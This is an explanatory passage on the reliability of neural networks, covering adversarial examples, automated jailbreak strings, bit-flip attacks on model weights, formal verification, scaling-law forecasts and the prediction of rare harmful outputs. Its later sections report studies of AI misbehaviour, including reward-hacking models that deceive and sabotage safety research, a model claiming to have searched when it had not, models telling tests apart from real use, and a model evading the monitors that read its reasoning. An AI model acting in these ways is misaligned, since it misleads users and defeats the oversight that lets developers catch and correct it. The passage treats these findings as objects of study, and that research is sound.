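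Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that real image classifiers have this weakness. They used the network's slopes to find changes, too small to see, that made it mislabel pictures. The altered pictures, now called adversarial examples, often fooled other networks trained separately. A year later Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with the argument above. They thought that networks were vulnerable because they behave too much like straight lines, whereas many people had blamed the complicated curves in a network's function. In the team's best-known example, a classifier labelled a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

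The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. Many other defences seemed effective only because their inventors tested them with weak attacks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference, six of them completely. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes robustness as often badly measured. Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks and the standard tool of the public ranking RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

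Progress in making classifiers robust has been slow. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests of RobustBench classifiers on 1,000 photographs, in which AutoAttack could change each input by up to 4/255. A 2020 model labelled 40.0 per cent of the attacked images and 70.5 per cent of the unaltered ones correctly. A 2023 model managed 53.6 and 75.0 per cent. An ordinary classifier would get almost nothing right under such an attack, but the best ordinary classifiers label about 90 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones, notes that papers on robust networks almost always omit the comparison with ordinary networks on unaltered images.

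Attackers of language models don't need to keep their changes small, since nobody has to mistake the altered prompt for the original. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of characters, mostly gibberish, that made chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse. Strings found using open models often worked on commercial ones too. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Like their predecessors in image recognition, the defenders had made the mistake of testing against attacks that did not adapt to the defence.

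Defences can still make attacks harder. Britain's AI Security Institute said in December 2025 that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that this took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

### Removing and rounding weights

Random and chosen changes to the weights show the same contrast. Engineers often prune a network, deleting parts of it to save memory. *PIP* (2025) removes whole layers from OPT, a family of language models, and reports the resulting perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 13 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

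| Share of layers removed | OPT with 1.3 billion weights | OPT with 6.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 13.2 |
| 12.5% | 20.4 | 15.6 |
| 21–22% | 38.7 | 19.8 |
| 29–31% | 98.9 | 35.3 |

The larger model still predicts text after losing ten of its 32 layers, though much less well. This is graceful degradation, at least at first, and few ordinary programs would survive losing a third of their code. Deleting individual weights does even less harm if they are the smallest ones. According to earlier work described in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026), engineers can delete 30 to 50 per cent of a language model's weights without retraining it, but performance collapses quickly beyond a certain point.

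Networks also tolerate coarse rounding of their weights. A 16-bit weight can take up to 65,536 values, and an 8-bit weight only 256. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, tested both formats on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion weights, scored 77 per cent with 16-bit weights and 79 per cent with 8-bit ones. With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance.

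Engineers choose what to delete when they prune a network, and rounding keeps each weight close to its old value. A random bit flip can change a weight much more. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit at a time while three language models worked through 13 sets of tasks. The largest average fall in accuracy, in writing code, was about 5 percentage points, or a net loss of one correct answer for every 20 tasks. Most falls were much smaller. When the researchers placed errors in particular layers, the last three or four were the most sensitive, because fewer layers remained to absorb the error. Masking in ordinary programs works in a similar way.

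### Rare disasters from random flips

Averages like these can hide a few very bad cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, randomly flipped bits in the 8-bit weights of a small OPT model at a rate of three in 10,000, which by my arithmetic is about 200,000 bits per trial. Perplexity stayed near normal in most of the 500 trials, but it went above 100 in 26 of the 500 (5.2 per cent) and reached 6,442 in the worst trial.

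Liu and Chen examined some of the bad trials and found single bits that could each ruin the model. This can happen because, in the linear case, changing a weight by *d* changes the layer's output by *d* times the input to that weight. Most inputs to the affected layer were between about −0.2 and 0.2, but channel 706 reached about 6. An error in a weight attached to that channel therefore changed the output about 30 times as much as the same error elsewhere.

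Their remedy is to mix the channels so that no single one holds such a large number. Two channels with values *a* and *b* become (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2, and a matching change to the weights keeps the layer's result the same, apart from rounding. Mixing the pair (6, 0) gives (4.2, 4.2). Spreading a value of 6 evenly over 768 channels leaves about 0.2 in each. In 1,000 further trials with random flips, none of the protected models they tested failed. The protection made the models up to 14 per cent slower at processing a prompt and up to 10 per cent slower at generating each token.

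### One weight, one bit

Mengxia Yu and colleagues had already found that deleting a single weight could destroy a 7-billion-weight language model's ability to write text, while deleting thousands of its other large weights did little harm. They called such weights super weights. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment on other models. Deleting the few super weights that Yu's team had listed for OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. Its score on a multiple-choice science test greatly understated the damage, falling only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, because a model can often still rank four given answers when it can no longer write a sentence.

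In five other models, deleting the largest weights had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not all language models depend on super weights in this way. Their evidence is incomplete, because they chose which weights to test in those five models by size, and a weight can be critical without being especially large.

An attacker can search for damaging bit flips more efficiently by first estimating their effects. For each weight, Guo and colleagues multiplied the slope of the model's error with respect to that weight by the largest change one bit flip could make while keeping the weight within the normal range for its layer. They then tried the 100 most promising flips. In a search of Qwen3-14B with 16-bit weights that took about 18 minutes, they found 40 bits that could each, when flipped alone, lower the model's MMLU score from 77 per cent to below the 25 per cent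 expected from guessing. The most damaging flip lowered it to zero.

The model has some 237 billion bits, so a random flip would hit one of those 40 about once in 6 billion tries. There may be more such bits, since the researchers tried only 100. Guo and colleagues also reduced a smaller model's accuracy to zero by flipping one bit. Other researchers had earlier flipped 500 sign bits in the same model, and it was still 94 per cent accurate on a simple task.

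An attacker needs a copy of the weights to find these bits, and then some way to flip them in the victim's memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) shows that bits can be flipped this way on a real graphics processor. Its attack used the disturbance between neighbouring rows of memory to flip bits, which cut the accuracy of some models by up to 80 per cent. The victim may not notice the damage at once. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes 50 flips that reduced the accuracy of a model with 32 billion weights to below 10 per cent but left its text about as fluent as before.

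The effect of a flipped bit also depends on how the computer stores the weights, as von Neumann saw with numbers in general. In an experiment from *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026), one flipped bit changed a single weight in an uncompressed model and 70 weights in a model compressed by a common method. In simulations of two newer methods, which generate weights from a short starting number called a seed, one flip changed 7.3 million weights with one method and 16.8 million with the other.

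### Rewording a prompt

Users of language models make small changes to the input whenever they rephrase a request. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts, such as colons, spaces and capital letters, and found that the accuracy of one Llama 2 model on a task differed by up to 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarises similar studies, in which white space or a polite phrase changed some of a model's answers.

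The leading models of the past year seem much steadier. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested several models on the same medical cases in four equivalent wordings and measured how well each model's answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.964 and GPT-5 scored 0.947, but some weaker open models changed their answers substantially. In *KairosAgent* (2026), a system that forecasts quantities such as traffic and energy use, rewording part of the instructions changed the accuracy of one reasoning step by −1.95 to +1.71 percentage points.

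Those results don't rule out larger effects on other tasks. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models choosing the 20 most important genes from a dataset. Two prompts with nearly the same meaning produced different lists, even though each prompt gave very stable lists when repeated. Repeating one prompt therefore can't show how much the output depends on its wording. The researchers concede that the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference between the lists may have been legitimate.

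Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. If a new wording turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, the score stays the same. A model that gets 90 per cent of questions right under each of ten wordings might get anything from none to 90 per cent of them right under all ten. The average is the relevant measure for someone who phrases a question once, in good faith, but an attacker can try all ten wordings and use the worst.

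### Proving that no small change matters

Testing can't show that no attack exists, but for some networks a proof can. Suppose a network takes one number *x* between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is to calculate the range of each value. Each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, so the method puts the sum between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the limit.

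This bound is relaxed (safe but looser than necessary) because it doesn't account for the fact that the two ReLUs can't both be 1. If the verifier splits the problem at *x* = 0, one ReLU is always 0 in each half, so the sum is at most 1. Splitting far enough gives an exact answer for any ReLU network. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Practical verifiers use better relaxed bounds and split only where they have to.

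Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how well current tools can verify neural networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the judges counted as wrong, including one from the winner, so verifiers need testing too.

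The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million weights. The winner proved all 18 statements about it, some of which allowed changes to only a single pixel. The networks closest in design to language models had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, and the winner proved 123 of 200 statements about them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but this result is hard to assess. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and a false proof here could easily have gone unnoticed because the people who set these problems had removed most of the ones with counterexamples.

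Developers can train networks to be easier to verify. The competition included problems from six image classifiers trained this way, and the table shows three of those classifiers. An image counts as proved only if the network labels it correctly and the verifier proves that no change within the limit alters the label.

| Image set | Largest change to each input | Right on unaltered images | Proved |
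|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 84% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57% | 35% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 42% | 28% |

The harder limit lowers accuracy on ordinary images, as adversarial training does. Across the six classifiers, the verifier also did not finish within 1,000 seconds on 5 per cent of images.

Guarantees of this kind are still mostly unavailable for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a related method to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. The largest openly released models have about a trillion, some 8,000 times as many. For very small changes to the numbers that represent a short text, the method certified that GPT-2's predicted next token would not change in 20 of 50 samples. The bounds include a safety factor that the researchers set by experiment. Some bounds were wrong with a factor of 1.5, and the researchers found no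 errors with 2.0, which is good evidence that the bounds hold but not proof.

### Certifying with noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of network size by treating the network as a black box. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published its best-known form in 2019. The program makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It then runs the network on every copy and takes the most common label.

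Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. If *p* is more than ½, no change to the image of size less than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of its squares over all inputs. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The formula works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(*p*) therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, even if the network's own constant is large or unknown. The label stays the same until *p* falls to ½, where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 0. Lowering *p* that far requires changing the image by at least σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where *p* is the value for the original image.

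On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, if σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, then *R* is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The certificate therefore covers turning a single input from black to white, which is a change of size 1, but not doing the same to two inputs, which is a change of √2, or about 1.41. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over 150,528 inputs alters each one by 0.003, which is less than one step of brightness.

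The program has to estimate *p*. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, *p* is at least 0.99993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and *R* is about 1.9. Doubling *R* with the same noise would take about 500 trillion copies, for much the same reason that testers can't establish very low failure rates. More noise would also increase *R*, but it makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues could certify 49 per cent of photographs from the large ImageNet collection, and only for changes smaller than 0.5.

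### Steady but wrong

A network that labels every image "cat" passes all these tests of steadiness, because no change to an image alters its answer. Certified accuracy gives such a network no credit for wrong answers, because it checks each answer against a known correct label. For a new image, the certificate shows that nearby images get the same label, but not that the label is right.

The distance is also only a rough measure of how much an input's meaning has changed. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left changes many inputs by a large amount without changing what the photograph shows, so a certificate for small changes usually doesn't cover it. A few altered pixels can turn a 3 into an 8 in a small image of a digit, and then the network should change its answer. Resisting attacks also doesn't make a network sort images as people do (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned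 categorization*).

Choosing a measure of distance can be awkward for text. For one set of problems in the competition, researchers took sentences such as questions to a medical chatbot, generated rewordings with the same meaning, and turned every sentence and rewording into 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box containing the numbers for each sentence and its rewordings, and asked whether a small network gave every point in the box the same label. The best verifiers settled all 1,080 cases, proving that the label stayed the same in 418 and finding counterexamples in 662. But a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, and a proof may not cover a rewording the researchers didn't generate, because it may lie outside the box.

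Engineers can specify a network's behaviour more directly when its inputs have a physical meaning. The competition's oldest problems concern ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can specify which advice is acceptable in which situations. The three best verifiers settled all 186 of these problems. Nobody has a comparable specification for whether a photograph shows a cat or a paragraph is good medical advice.

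## Predicting what trained models will do

When nobody can write a specification for a model, developers have to measure its behaviour and extrapolate. They can forecast fairly well how accurately a language model will predict text on average. They find it harder to forecast when a model will acquire a particular ability, or how often it will do something harmful that never happened in tests.

### Scaling laws

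In pretraining, companies train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They then train it to follow instructions and solve problems, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results.

The usual measure of pretraining is the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. The loss is the average of these numbers over a whole text, and equals the logarithm of the perplexity.

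In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of the computing used in training, roughly as *C*^(−0.05). Ten times the computing therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for a model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28.

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training would remove, because text is never fully predictable. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.99. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about the same computing, it gives 1.94. Hoffmann's team built the smaller model, and it beat Gopher on most tests. Kaplan's team had also found smooth curves, but had wrongly concluded from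 them that most extra computing should go into larger models.

In 2023, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

### When the trend changes

A scaling law describes one way of training, and developers keep changing how they train. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's public methods and data. At the largest scale they tested, better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, and better model designs 3.7 times. Someone who knows the scaling law and next year's computing budget still has to guess how much data and model designs will improve.

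In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the 13 results. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A power law alone would not produce this acceleration, because if computing power grows by the same factor every year, the law makes the loss fall by slightly less each year.

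One possible explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. That would fit what Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. If gw is right, the fast rate may not last. The steeper line also covers only about nine months, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve's shape is partly due to how OpenAI measured it.

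The loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. The earlier OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), now at Anthropic, similarly calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that later training doesn't affect it.

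A model can have a very high loss and still be very capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of 0, so its loss is infinite, but it could still do almost any job.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

When OpenAI published its curve, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such predictions are possible.

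That year Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities they called emergent, meaning that larger models have them and smaller ones don't. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply from that size. Scores for Google's LaMDA models also rose sharply, but only from 68 billion weights. Wei's team concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

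In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford replied that most of the jumps came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer. When they instead measured how far GPT-3's answers to sums were from the correct digits, the models improved smoothly with size. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them with similarly strict rules.

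If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p*, the model completes the task with probability *pⁿ*.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | about 0% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

For a task of 20 steps, raising the accuracy of each step, *p*, from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the model's success rate from about 1% to about 36%. The success rate is a continuous function of *p* with a Lipschitz constant of 20, so it can rise steeply but does not jump.

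Even with this explanation, the jump is real, because a calculation with 16 of its 20 steps right is useless to someone who needs a correct answer. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as incremental improvements that crossed "an invisible capability line", after which much harder coding problems became feasible. In the interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, the researcher also links the sense of sudden progress to reliability and fewer errors per step.

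Forecasters can get more warning of a jump by measuring individual steps as well as completed tasks. As the per-step success rate *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the success rate on whole tasks rises only from 1 to 4 per cent, and a forecaster who looks only at whole tasks may expect little more. Measuring the steps lets the forecaster see the improvement coming, much as someone watching the sums in binary search could have seen them approach the limit. But the forecaster has to know what the steps are, and some jumps remain even when the score is continuous. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found such jumps on tasks where models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value.

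### Forecasting one task at a time

Meta used both kinds of measurement for Llama 3 in 2024. Its researchers predicted how much probability the finished model would give to the correct answers on a science test, then used results from other models to convert that into the percentage of questions it would answer correctly. They extrapolated across a 10,000-fold increase in computation, and their prediction was only slightly too low.

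OpenAI had similar success predicting GPT-4's performance on part of a programming test, but its report also described a task called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise even if it turned out badly. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, yet GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

Such reversals make it risky to judge the method by its successes. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed earlier results in 2025 and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend on only 39 per cent of the tasks. Another approach is to train a small model further on the task, which makes the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. Charlie Snell and colleagues used this in 2024 to predict, in some cases, whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing. That is a much smaller increase than the ten-thousandfold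 one covered by the forecast of GPT-4's loss.

Averaging over many tasks makes the trend smoother, but its rate can still change. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from seven months to about three and a half. Over two years, the old rate implies growth of about 11 times and the new one more than 100 times. The measured trend also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress after reasoning models arrived, but did not find this on a test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

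### Estimating the worst case from near misses

A thousand harmless answers show only that the rate of harmful ones is probably below three in 1,000 (the rule of three). A model that answers billions of questions could still give millions of harmful answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues learn more from a small test by measuring how close each question came to producing a harmful answer (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

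A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may occasionally give a dangerous answer to a question it usually refuses. Jones and colleagues call the chance of this the question's elicitation probability, *p*. They can often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if the model never produces the dangerous answer.

They then study how *p* grows for the worst question as the number of questions, *n*, increases. Their method comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a shorter record. It assumes that for the most dangerous questions

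ln(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. In practice, the formula means that −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the worst question in 100 has a *p* of 0.1 per cent and the worst in 1,000 has a *p* of 1 per cent:

| Number of questions | −ln *p* for the worst | *p* for the worst |
|---|---|---|
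| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues tried this by asking several Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the score of the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but some forecasts were far off, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

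Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one particular sentence. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a telltale keyword, and the researchers correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst question would produce such an answer in more than half of attempts.

They also had a model answer multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions. Where no instructions in the small test had made the harmful choice more likely than not, the forecast of its highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, a modest improvement over the simpler method's 0.18.

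A deployment can be risky even if no single question is likely to get a harmful answer. If 100,000 questions each have one chance in 100,000 of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues can also estimate this combined risk, but all their forecasts assume that the test questions come from the same source as the later ones. Attackers who adapt their questions to the model break that assumption. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many questions as the tests, because checking larger forecasts would have cost too much.

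### Rehearsing a release

Developers can make test questions more realistic by taking them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations that users had with the previous model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A third model then counts how many replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

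Across releases in the GPT-5 series, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour usually agreed to within a factor of two to five. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where the two methods could be compared, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for predictions based on a set of prompts that had previously led to misbehaviour.

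For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Many rates barely changed, which made that assumption hard to beat. The simulation was more accurate than the assumption on eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software around the model. Without those differences, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

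The method can't measure the rate of failures that are too rare to appear in the simulation. If a disaster occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has less than a 10 per cent chance of containing one. Combining the simulation with a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues might help, provided there are near misses to measure.

### Narrow training with broad effects

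Developers and their customers often train a finished model further for a particular job. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that users had not asked for made it misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It recommended dangerous actions and said that AI should enslave humanity. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, whereas the original model never did.

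Betley and colleagues had asked other researchers beforehand to rate a list of possible results, and they rated the actual ones as highly surprising. Betley's team also trained a model on the same insecure code, but in examples where the user said it was for a lesson on security. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so a small change in the stated reason for the code changed how far the effect spread.

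Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues soon produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. It appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that became stronger in the misaligned models, and linked it to villainous characters in the training text. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour reversed most of the change.

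In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage safety research. This could happen in ordinary training. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not develop.

In these results, a small change had a large effect that almost nobody foresaw. The failure was partial, since Betley's model still answered most of the selected questions acceptably and misbehaved less often on a broader set. Developers could have detected the change by asking the model ordinary questions after the training, but they would have missed it if they had tested only the code it wrote.

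### Long tasks and changing uses

The table of steps also suggests why a model that does well on short tests may fail on long jobs. Many models now work as agents, taking hundreds of actions in a row, such as editing files and running programs. An agent with 99 per cent accuracy per action would complete 100 actions without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time.

Agents can notice and repair their mistakes, much as Laguerre's method recovers when disturbed. If an agent makes a mistake in 5 per cent of its actions but repairs four-fifths of those mistakes, its effective error rate is 1 per cent, and its chance of completing 100 actions without an unrepaired mistake rises from 0.6 to 37 per cent. However, Akshit Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that language models made more mistakes when the record of their work already contained some. Models that reasoned before each step largely avoided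 this.

Success over a long task can't be predicted from a single error rate. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 4 hours and 50 minutes. If it had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 93 minutes. METR's estimate for 80 per cent success was 27 minutes. Some short tasks are evidently hard for the model for reasons other than length.

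A test may also reward something other than what users want. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study of code changes written by AI agents for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The projects' maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

The operational profile also changes, partly because people give a more capable model different work, so conversations with the old model become a poorer guide to how the new one will behave. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's life than between successive models, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. The average error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44 when they used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones.

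### Models that recognise tests

Even ordinary software can behave differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A language model can learn to recognise tests from its training, without anyone programming it to do so.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of the records from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of those from real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, GPT-5.2 also stated in its reasoning, without being asked, that it was being tested. It did so in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

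Suppose a model misbehaves in one run in 100 when it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only one run in 10,000. Running the same tests more times would only make the estimate of that lower rate more precise. Models don't always behave differently when they suspect a test, so the real distortion may be much smaller, but testers can't work out its size from the test results alone.

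Newer models appear to be getting better at detecting when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier. METR's researchers compared 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) with 36 tests of ability, and found in November 2026 that recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart. The models often detected that the setting looked fake or that the task was a trap.

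Rehearsals based on real conversations avoid much of this problem. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, all three measures of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar forecast for the company's internal coding work, where the simulation also has to imitate files, programs and websites. With enough supporting information, the simulation produced imitations that another model could barely tell from real records.

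Ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to do something disastrous, such as copying itself to an outside server. Testers have to stage such opportunities, and models notice the staging. Testers can look for signs that a model suspects a test in its written reasoning, but in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading the monitors that read this reasoning.
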